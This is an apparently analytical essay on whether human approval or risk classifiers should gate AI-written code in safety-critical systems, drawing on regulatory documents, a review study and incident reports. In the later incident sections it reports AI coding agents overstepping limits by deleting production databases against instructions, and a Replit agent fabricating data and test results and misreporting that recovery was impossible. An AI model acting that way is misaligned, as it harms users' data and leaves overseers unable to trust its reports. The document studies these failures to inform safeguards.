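*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes fast and high-risk lanes for pull requests. It names false classification as a potentially critical drawback, because a dangerous change in the fast lane would miss the rigorous review it needs. Vercel publishes enough data to estimate how often this happens. Its classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, and the remaining 7% and 8% LOW.

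Some of those labels are probably right. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment beside the encryption code, for example, is a security change only in name. But the percentages leave out any change whose effect on data integrity or security nobody recognised, and Vercel doesn't explain how it classified the changes.

Suppose a supplier of hospital records systems handles 400 pull requests a week, as Vercel's repository does, and one in ten affects data integrity. That makes 2,080 such requests a year, of which the classifier would label about 146 LOW. If one in 100 of the LOW requests contained a serious fault, and a human reviewer would have caught half of those faults, shipping these requests without review would let through about three extra serious faults every four years. The fault rate and the catch rate are guesses, and the supplier would need its own figures for both before it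 could call the system safe.

The protected-path rule catches some of the 146, because a person must approve any change to a listed file, regardless of the model's assessment. If the rule covered 80% of them, 29 a year would remain, or 1.4 in every 100 data-integrity changes. Vercel does not report the actual share. A firm could raise it by listing every folder that handles patient data, but the rule and the model are likely to miss the same changes. A model easily recognises an edit to a folder called "authentication", which is also a folder that people remember to list. The edits it misses are more likely to be in ordinary-looking files that nobody listed. A rule that covers 80% of all data-integrity changes may therefore cover far fewer of the ones the model misses. The 100-file rule would catch almost none of them, because a subtle fault seldom involves 100 files.

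Meta's risk score illustrates the same limit. Adams and colleagues give as an example a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents. Among 100,000 changes of which 100 cause incidents, it would flag 10,000 changes, including 60 of the 100. A flagged change would be over thirteen times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the 90,000 unflagged changes would still cause 40 incidents. RADAR's actual thresholds are much stricter, and it adds further checks. Even so, a good ranking of changes by risk can leave a great deal of harm among the changes nobody reads, because there are so many of them.

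*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* suggests monitoring the classifications continuously. Vercel's dispute link covers only changes that an engineer happens to look at. A firm would learn more by having people read a random sample of the LOW changes each week. That would at least give it a miss rate, though for some patients it would come after their data had been disclosed.

### Whether a diff can show the risk

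All these estimates depend on the assumption that a careful reviewer could tell how risky a change was. But in a tightly coupled system, where one part depends on details of many others, the changed lines may not contain the information needed to judge the risk.

In an example from Bates, a developer writes a background job to find inactive users, which needs each user's ID, activity count and date of last activity. An existing data object holds all three, so the developer passes it to an outside service. The types match and the tests pass. But the object also contains the user's complete record, including name and email address, and the outside service stores whatever it receives. The new code contains no reference to an email address. Customer.io's system found the leak by tracing the object back to its definition elsewhere in the code and following the data out to the service.

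Intercom had a similar surprise when it tried its agent on old pull requests. The agent objected to a one-line wording change on a screen, which by subject and size was about as low-risk as a change can be. The engineers assumed the agent was wrong until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase.

Vercel's classifier receives only a change's diff, title and description, and labels the change LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in them. It might have flagged the call to an outside service in Bates's example, but it could not have determined what the object contained. That limitation is acceptable for a marketing site, but a classifier for a records system needs to read the surrounding code, and it should send a change to a person when it can't establish what the change affects.

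The categories don't transfer well either. Meta's list of safe changes includes added logging, and Vercel classifies tests and refactors as LOW. In a hospital records system, a new log line can copy patients' names into a file that every support engineer can open. The tidy-up that turned `and` into `or` would have been submitted as a refactor, and if an agent had then altered the test to match, both changes would have been classified as low-risk. Meta seems to have seen part of this problem, since RADAR rejects agent tasks with the word "test" in their names to prevent unsupervised automated changes to the testing system.

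Low-risk changes are even harder to identify in infusion pumps. If one processor runs the display, the alarms and the motor, a slower screen animation can delay the instruction that stops the motor. An agent could trace every function call and still miss this, because the fault depends on how long the code takes to run on that chip. Intercom's insistence on small changes doesn't help much, since ten small changes can each add a little delay and the motor may stop late only after the tenth.

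A firm can avoid some of this guesswork by changing the system instead of the classifier. A hospital supplier could keep its help pages in a separate repository and run them on a server that has no access to the patient database. An agent could not then open patient records through those pages, so the supplier could let it ship changes to them without asking a model to judge each diff. The supplier would still need to guard against a page that asks patients to type in their details. Fewer parts of pump firmware can be isolated this way, because the parts that look harmless often share memory and processor time with the parts that deliver the drug.

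## The case for requiring human approval, or for excluding generative models

If the risk of a change often can't be judged from the changed lines, a firm can't safely let software choose which changes a person will see. It could instead have an authorised person approve every change to a regulated or safety-critical system, however harmless it looks. A stricter option is to keep generative models, including the language models behind coding agents, out of critical functions. Medicines regulators have set out both positions in unusual detail. They enforce good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how a factory makes, tests and documents a drug.

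### The warning letter to Purolea

In late October 2025, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. They found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened straight onto the manufacturing area. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and accepted its suppliers' test certificates without checking that they were reliable. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, deals mostly with familiar faults like these.

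In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, Hubmayr calls this the first FDA manufacturing letter to cite inappropriate use of AI. The firm's owner had told the investigators that she used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents produced procedures, drug specifications (the limits a product must meet), and master production records (the recipes staff follow for every batch).

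Purolea's quality unit, which approves or rejects the firm's products and procedures, did not review these documents for accuracy and compliance before anyone relied on them. The FDA cited this failure as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), a section of the federal drug manufacturing rules. The unit had also failed to ensure that somebody reviewed the batch records before the products shipped.

The investigators then found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation (showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification). The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA treated her answer as further evidence of overreliance on AI.

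By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. The FDA also told the firm to show that the products still on sale were sound and to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

A warning letter gives the agency's view of the law, and no court has tested this one. It is also poor evidence of how often agents make mistakes, since the firm had leaves on its factory floor and would probably have written bad procedures without AI. The letter is more useful for the rule the FDA applied, which depends on the type of activity. A person must clear everything an agent contributes to GMP work, and the agency made no exception for output that looked low-risk. The requirement does not cover work outside GMP, such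 as the firm's holiday rota.

### What carries over to software

Purolea's agents wrote manufacturing documents, and the FDA set no rule for code in this letter. But a master production record is similar to a program in that it fixes in advance what the factory will do, and an error in it reaches every batch made from it. The duty to check the documents also came from existing rules, which apply whether a person or an AI drafts them.

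The case also shows that a reader who checks only the words on the page won't notice a missing requirement unless she already knows it belongs there. Suppose a hospital supplier asks an agent to build a new screen for patient records, and the agent leaves out the log of who opened each record. Every line in the diff may be correct, so a reviewer would notice the missing log only if she knew the hospital's legal duties herself instead of relying on the agent to know them.

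Code is easier to test than a written procedure. A computer can run a new program thousands of times before release and compare each result with the expected one, whereas a firm can test a written procedure only by having people follow it. Documents therefore depend more on human reading than code does. This is a reason not to apply the FDA's remedy unchanged to software, although tests don't help with a requirement that nobody thought to test.

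### The quality unit and the individual signature

American drug rules settled who must approve such documents long before anyone used AI agents. Section 211.22(c) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The unit can also reject finished batches. Regulators expect it to be independent of production, a separation of duties that stops a manager with a late order from overruling the person who wants to hold it back.

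The rules for master production records also require one person to prepare and sign the record and a second to check it independently and sign it too. An agent does not count as a person under these rules, so a drug manufacturer that lets an agent draft the record still needs two people to take responsibility for it. If the manufacturer treated the agent as the first signatory, it would lose one of its two human checks, as happens when a single developer on GitHub merges an agent's work.

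If a drug firm signs such records electronically, a separate set of FDA rules, 21 CFR Part 11, governs the signatures. Each signature must belong to one person, and the firm may not reuse it or reassign it to anyone else. The firm must verify that person's identity beforehand and hold them accountable for what they do under their signature. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

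Part 11 requires an individual signer so that nobody can disown a decision later. If six engineers share the account "release-team", an investigator who finds a faulty change can't tell which of them approved it, and each can say that a colleague might have done it. An agent that works under an engineer's login creates a worse record, because it names a person who may never have seen the change. Giving the agent its own signed identity, as Monperrus proposes, would show which agent acted, but the record would still lack the individual that Part 11 requires.

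Part 11 governs how people sign, but other rules decide which records need a signature, so a firm can't infer from Part 11 alone that a person must approve every code change. Neither a valid signature nor a tap on a Yubico security key proves that anyone examined the record.

### Human approval in guidance on agents

Government cybersecurity agencies also want people to approve some of what agents do, though not as much as the FDA demanded of Purolea. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) in May. They define agentic AI by its ability to plan and act without human intervention, and warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. In an accompanying notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises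 organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks.

Within those limits, the agencies want meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, according to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. They do not ask for human sign-off on every action. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

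Vercel could accept most of this, because it also sends risky changes to people. But if a firm applies the wording about irreversible actions to the harm a release might cause, and not just to the code, nearly every change that can affect access to patient data needs a person's approval.

### Draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed to exclude generative models from the most important decisions in drug manufacturing. On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a three-month consultation on a draft of *Annex 22*, a new annex on AI to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines regulators. The annex covers AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality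 or data integrity.

The draft allows only models that are static, meaning they do not adapt while in use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs. A camera system trained to reject cracked tablets could qualify if the maker froze it before testing, but not if it kept learning from each day's tablets. The draft excludes generative AI and language models, and says firms should not use them in critical GMP applications. Firms may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

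Even a permitted model must pass demanding tests. An expert in the manufacturing process sets the acceptance criteria beforehand, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Its developers must never see the test data, which the firm keeps in one controlled place, logging every access. Generative AI is not recommended for producing test data or the correct answers that go with them. If the model, the system around it or the process later changes, the firm must consider retesting.

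Under the draft, a firm may test less if a human operator makes the final decision, but it must then define the operator's responsibility, keep records and monitor how consistently the operator performs, much as it would for any other manual process. For a sufficiently critical process, the operator may need to review every output.

### Why repeatable output matters

A test result is easier to rely on when the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose a language model decides whether to release a batch, and for one particular set of laboratory results it gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. A single test of that case has a 99% chance of missing the error, and the firm would need to run the case about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A deterministic model that gets the case wrong does so every time, so one test is enough to find the error.

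This advantage holds only for cases that somebody thinks to test. To estimate the overall error rate, a firm would need to check about the same number of randomly drawn cases for either kind of model. A deterministic model can also be consistently wrong. The draft's rule therefore helps most where a firm can list the dangerous cases in advance.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, makes a related objection. Drug makers already validate tests on living cells, which vary by nature, and people vary even more. The industry handles this by measuring the variation, setting limits and checking that each operator can do the job. Drapeau accepts that language models are harder to control than a cell test, but attributes this to varying output combined with other properties. The firm may be unable to inspect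 the training data, the model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer, and the vendor may change the model without the firm knowing.

These are good reasons to doubt that randomness alone justifies the exclusion, and to keep language models out of critical decisions until someone can answer them.

### Industry's objections and the draft's status

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. According to the EMA's notes (2026) of a meeting on 4 February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to be more flexible and allow language models in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework. The regulators took no position, but warned that detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context.

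The EMA then reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public day for experts to present evidence and a closed day for the drafting group to review it. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the agency's questions about guardrails, the controls meant to stop a model's mistakes from doing damage: how reliably they can catch fabricated data, what human oversight would still be necessary, and whether there are any critical decisions where no combination of the two would be enough. On the draft agenda, every topic had a lead speaker from an industry or professional association, so the public day probably gave more time to making such models acceptable than to excluding them.

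In February the EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. A consultant's column of 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, still describes the annex as a consultation draft. On the June timetable, the exclusion is still a proposal in December 2026, and drug makers don't know whether inspectors still want what they proposed in July 2025.

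### AI in plants that control physical equipment

Cybersecurity agencies reached a similar conclusion about operational technology, the computer systems that control physical processes such as water treatment, dams and traffic signals. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, which an operator may act on.

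The agencies accept some uses of AI in a plant. They describe small predictive models that already detect anomalies in equipment and help keep it in a safe state. Language models typically work in the business network, on data exported from the plant, and the agencies encourage this separation from the machinery. For example, a water company can send pump readings to a model that suggests a maintenance schedule, without giving the model a permanent connection to the control network.

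The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Plants should also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. One reason for this caution is that AI may not respond within the strict time limits of a control system. People are slower still, so a valve that must close within a tenth of a second needs ordinary, tested control software as its safeguard, rather than human approval.

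### A running model and the code it wrote

Both documents are about models that produce new outputs while the plant is running. Code that a model wrote earlier is different because it stays fixed once the manufacturer has saved it, even if the model would write something different today. Engineers can read the code, test it, compare it with an earlier version and install the same copy on every machine.

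If a nurse can enter rates from 0.1 to 999.0 millilitres an hour in steps of 0.1, the infusion pump's check has 9,990 possible entries to handle. A computer can test all of them against a drug limit of 20 in well under a second. With the mistaken `or` in the check, the pump would wrongly accept 9,790 of them, and the test would reveal the mistake whether a person or a model had written it. If a language model instead judged each entry as the nurse typed it, the manufacturer would have to test every entry many times to get comparable assurance, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

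Drapeau identifies four controls in draft Annex 22 that are hard to apply to a language model. Most of the difficulty disappears when the firm tests the finished program instead of the model.

| Control in the draft | Language model making decisions in the plant | Program that a language model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data the model has never seen | The firm can't inspect the training data | The program has no training data, but an agent that sees the tests can write code to fit them |
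| Record why the system reached each result | The model's explanation may not match how it got there | An engineer can trace the result through the code |
| Flag uncertain results | The model can be fluent and wrong without any warning | The program can refuse any input outside set limits |
| Prevent unapproved changes | The vendor may alter the model | The firm keeps the code and decides when to replace it |

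Testing the finished program still gives limited evidence of how it will behave. Few programs have only 9,990 possible inputs. A hospital records system takes requests from many users in many orders, so nobody can try them all. Fixed code can also behave differently from one run to the next when the result depends on timing, as when a screen animation sometimes delays a motor. If a program calls a language model while it runs, its behavior also depends on the model's output, no matter who wrote the rest of the code.

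Unattended shipping also weakens the argument, because code stays fixed only until someone replaces it. At 400 changes a week, each deployed as it merges, a version stays in use for an average of 25 minutes. The firm can rerun the 9,990 entries for every new version, but it can't repeat a week of trials on real pumps each time. If agents keep changing the code, the firm must either repeat the slow tests or show that each change couldn't have affected their results.

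The reasoning behind Annex 22 applies differently to agents that write code and agents that approve it. Others can test the program a writing agent produces, whereas a reviewing agent makes a fresh decision about each change and may accept one it previously rejected. Where that decision directly affects the quality of a drug, the reviewing agent looks much like the running model that the annex is meant to exclude. On this reading, a drug maker could let an agent write the software for its tablet press but could not let another agent release it. Inspectors might disagree, since the annex doesn't mention code review.

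### Barring models from writing the code

Neither document bans generated code. Annex 22 covers models that acquired their function through training "rather than being explicitly programmed", and it does not discuss programs that a model wrote. The agencies' strongest warning about operational technology concerns safety decisions. Anyone who wants to keep generative models from writing safety-critical code needs a separate argument.

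The argument would be that testing and review developed to catch human mistakes. Experienced engineers know where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, and they ask about those places. A model may fail elsewhere, in code that is neat and confidently commented, and may repeat the same error across fifty files in an afternoon. If nobody can predict where the faults will be, passing the usual checks is weaker evidence that the code is sound than it is for code a person wrote.

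That would justify more checking and, in some systems, might justify waiting until researchers know more about the faults. It would not justify a general ban, because firms can't predict every mistake a human programmer will make either. They accept a programmer's code based on what they can establish about the finished program and how the team developed it. Justifying a ban would require evidence that models' faults get through these checks more often than people's do. If they don't, a ban would prevent useful work, including faster security repairs, without making patients safer.

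### Approval without examination

The usual reply to the first position is that approval adds nothing when the approver cannot examine the work. Purolea is a good example. In the view of Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the problem was that nobody had reviewed the AI's output and that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". She did not think the FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. If the owner had signed every document without learning the rules, the firm would still have had no process validation.

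Knowledgeable reviewers can fail as well. In the Pharmaceutical Online column, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, which are departures from the approved process. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Months later, a periodic review showed that one site's deviations had all been rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It lowered the score when familiar terms such as "sterile" were missing, so some events that deserved a high rating never got one.

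Reading each rating more carefully might not have helped, because the pattern appeared only when somebody compared a few months of results. The company responded by requiring staff to make a formal change request and an assessment before using the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. Reviewing each change might also miss small delays that add up in a pump's motor control, so somebody has to examine the whole system now and then, as well as the latest diff.

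Requiring human approval makes sense only if the approver can refuse, understands the system and has something to examine. Drapeau suggests a way to test this. A firm would qualify a person to review one version of a system for one task, and would reassess the qualification if the person, version or task changed. The test would include known kinds of error, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A hospital supplier could similarly add an access check that wrongly uses `or` instead of `and` to a reviewer's practice queue. If she misses this kind of fault eight times out of ten, her approval gives little protection against it, and the supplier needs a different check.

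Examining changes also takes time. If a supplier ships 400 changes a week and splits the approvals between two people, each change gets about 12 minutes, even if the reviewers do nothing else in a 40-hour week.

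## Whether human approval prevents failures

More time for each change helps only if reviewers find serious faults when they look. The earlier comparison between the cost of a review and the harm it prevents left unknown the chance, *q*, that a person catches a serious fault the agents missed. The case for mandatory approval depends on *q* being fairly high. Monperrus thinks it is low for the subtle errors that matter most.

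### What reviewers catch

Monperrus relies on two studies of Microsoft from before language models wrote code. According to Monperrus, Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that developers reviewed code largely to find defects, but that most of their comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about the author's intent. The title of a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford states its conclusion, *Code reviews do not find bugs*. Monperrus takes "bugs" to mean deep faults of logic, and reports that the three researchers saw the main value of review in sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

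These findings give little reason to expect a reviewer to spot an `or` that should be an `and`. But comments don't show how many faults reviewers missed. If two of a reviewer's hundred comments concern serious faults, the code may have contained only those two, or forty. Serious faults are also rare, so even a perfect reviewer would comment mostly on smaller things. And programmers may check their code more carefully when they know a colleague will read it, in which case review prevents faults that never appear in any comment.

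Planting known faults, as in the practice queue described earlier, would measure *q* more directly, but if half of the changes contain a fault, reviewers will be far more alert than they are at work, where only one change in thousands may contain one. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. A team that finds 10 of 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%, whereas finding 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%. To test for over-trust, the experimenter can give two groups the same code, tell one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an agent did, and compare the faults found and the time spent.

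### Review at a company that doubled its output

Much of the worry about human approval is about what happens to it as agents produce more code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is that AI multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46.

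By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
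| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from roughly 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The most likely explanation is that people are examining a smaller share of the changes closely, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, as noted earlier about Vercel's similar finding.

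Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than people's. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The AI-labelled changes may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence of what reviewers thought. But it suggests that review declined more because of the volume of changes than because reviewers especially trusted agents, which supports the earlier case for asking people to read fewer changes.

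### What a flat revert rate can show

Quality held up on the available measures when the company went without much of its human review. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. These results do not necessarily mean that human review had been catching very little.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. Suppose reviewers catch half of the faults that would otherwise lead to a revert, and that the company dropped reviews at random. Then 55.5% of those faults would get through at 89% coverage and 66% at 68% coverage, so the revert rate would rise by about a fifth. If only reviews with written comments catch anything, it would rise by about a ninth. Better models, or the automated reviewers that the company introduced at the same time, could easily have cancelled an increase of that size. A flat revert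 rate is therefore consistent with human reviewers catching nothing, and also with their catching half of the faults while something else improved.

As in Vercel's trial, the revert rate leaves out faults that nobody notices and those that somebody fixes without undoing the change. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported faults, they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found no significant difference between the numbers of bug fixes and new features that developers opened in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored change. That is reassuring about faults that show up quickly, but one like the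 altered access check could stay hidden for months.

Even if the failure rate really is flat, the number of failures rises with output. If a hospital supplier triples the number of changes it ships and the same fraction expose patient data, three times as many of them will expose it.

### Reading, authorising and limiting

After a failure, people often call for a human in the loop, which can mean any of three safeguards. The first is reviewing the code for faults. The second is authorising the release, which means deciding that a particular version may go live and confirming that it goes to the right place. The third is limiting what the releaser can do, through narrow permissions, delays before deletion and automatic stops, to reduce the damage from a mistake by a person or an agent.

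At a hospital supplier, a reviewer might read the code that checks access, a release manager might confirm that every server runs the approved version, and an administrator might deny the release account permission to delete patient records. Each could do their job perfectly and still miss a failure that the others are there to prevent. Asking which of these safeguards was missing gives a rather different view of the best-known failures.

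### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

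The agent released no code, so a rule that a person must approve every merge would not have applied.

According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the PocketOS agent's prompt included a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Crane now wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to a person. That would probably have prevented this deletion if the message had said that the volume held live customer data. If it had shown only the volume's ID, a busy developer might have guessed, as the agent did, that a deletion requested during staging work would affect only staging.

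Limits on the agent's access would have been more dependable. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it gave full access to the Railway account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but its interface didn't make the right choice obvious. A token that could manage only domains would have made the deletion impossible, whatever the agent decided.

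Railway's own protections were also incomplete. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

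Accounts of the damage conflict because many reporters wrote before it was clear what had survived. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a permanent loss of about three months of data and says Crane rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters, and Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later confirmed that the data was back. Cooper told Leib that restoring it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore about 30 hours of disruption and a lot of manual work by rental companies.

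That outcome could somewhat reassure a hospital that feared losing its records, but backups would not have helped if the agent had instead copied the records to a public website.

### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

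Lemkin had clearly withheld his approval, but the agent could still reach the database and the platform still carried out the agent's commands. An approval step would have prevented the deletion only if the platform had blocked the command until a person authorised it.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. An engineer who believed the agent might have given up on a recovery that would have worked, so a firm should also have a way to check what an agent did without relying on the agent's account.

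Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit's main fix was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without putting live code at risk. These fixes limit what the agent can reach and don't require people to read more code.

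### The disputed outages at Amazon

Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes much of the press coverage. In December 2025, a tool that customers of its cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending stopped working. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and said that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". In the Financial Times's own *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

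Amazon blames the event on misconfigured access controls rather than AI. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries, and could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so a limit had failed. It also began requiring peer review for production access, which suggests that it thought a second person would help. This is the one case in which ordinary approval probably would have worked, because a colleague would only have had to ask why anyone wanted to delete the environment of a running service, not find a subtle fault in hundreds of lines of code. But if the new peer review covers only who gets access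 and not each use of it, an engineer with legitimate access could still let an agent do the same thing.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. It also cites CNBC's report of a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, who planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted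 changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It says the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's version is right, the AI's mistake reached the live system through an engineer who didn't catch it. A second engineer would have caught it only if she knew the system better than the people who wrote the wiki. If she had checked the advice against the same page, the two would have matched. In the Financial Times's version, Amazon's managers believed that senior sign-off would help, but that doesn't show whether it did. Neither version describes the faulty changes in enough detail to tell whether a reviewer would have spotted them.

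### Knight Capital

The most expensive of these failures, at the American broker Knight Capital, did not involve AI. Knight's trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order system ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described what happened in an order settling its case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

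According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on eight servers in stages, and a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag therefore started Power Peg on the eighth server, while the other seven handled it correctly.

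Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they had filled it. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the rest of Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Reviewing the new code might not have prevented Knight's failure. A very careful reviewer might have objected to reusing an old flag, but the change also removed Power Peg, so the reuse would have been harmless if the code had reached every server. Knight needed a check on the release, but it had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and prevented the event.

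This is the best evidence in these cases for a second check, though a human need not have done it. The check was to confirm that eight servers held the same code, which a short program can do after every release. Human approval would have been less useful than that program if the approver had only asked the technician whether the job was done.

People at Knight also had chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about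 $50 million even if someone had understood the problem at once and stopped it within five minutes. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders much sooner.

Knight's attempt to undo the release made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and customers' orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. Vercel and Intercom rely on quick reverts to contain mistakes. This is usually sensible, but a revert is also a change to a live system, so a firm has to know that the older version is safe with the data and messages the system now receives.

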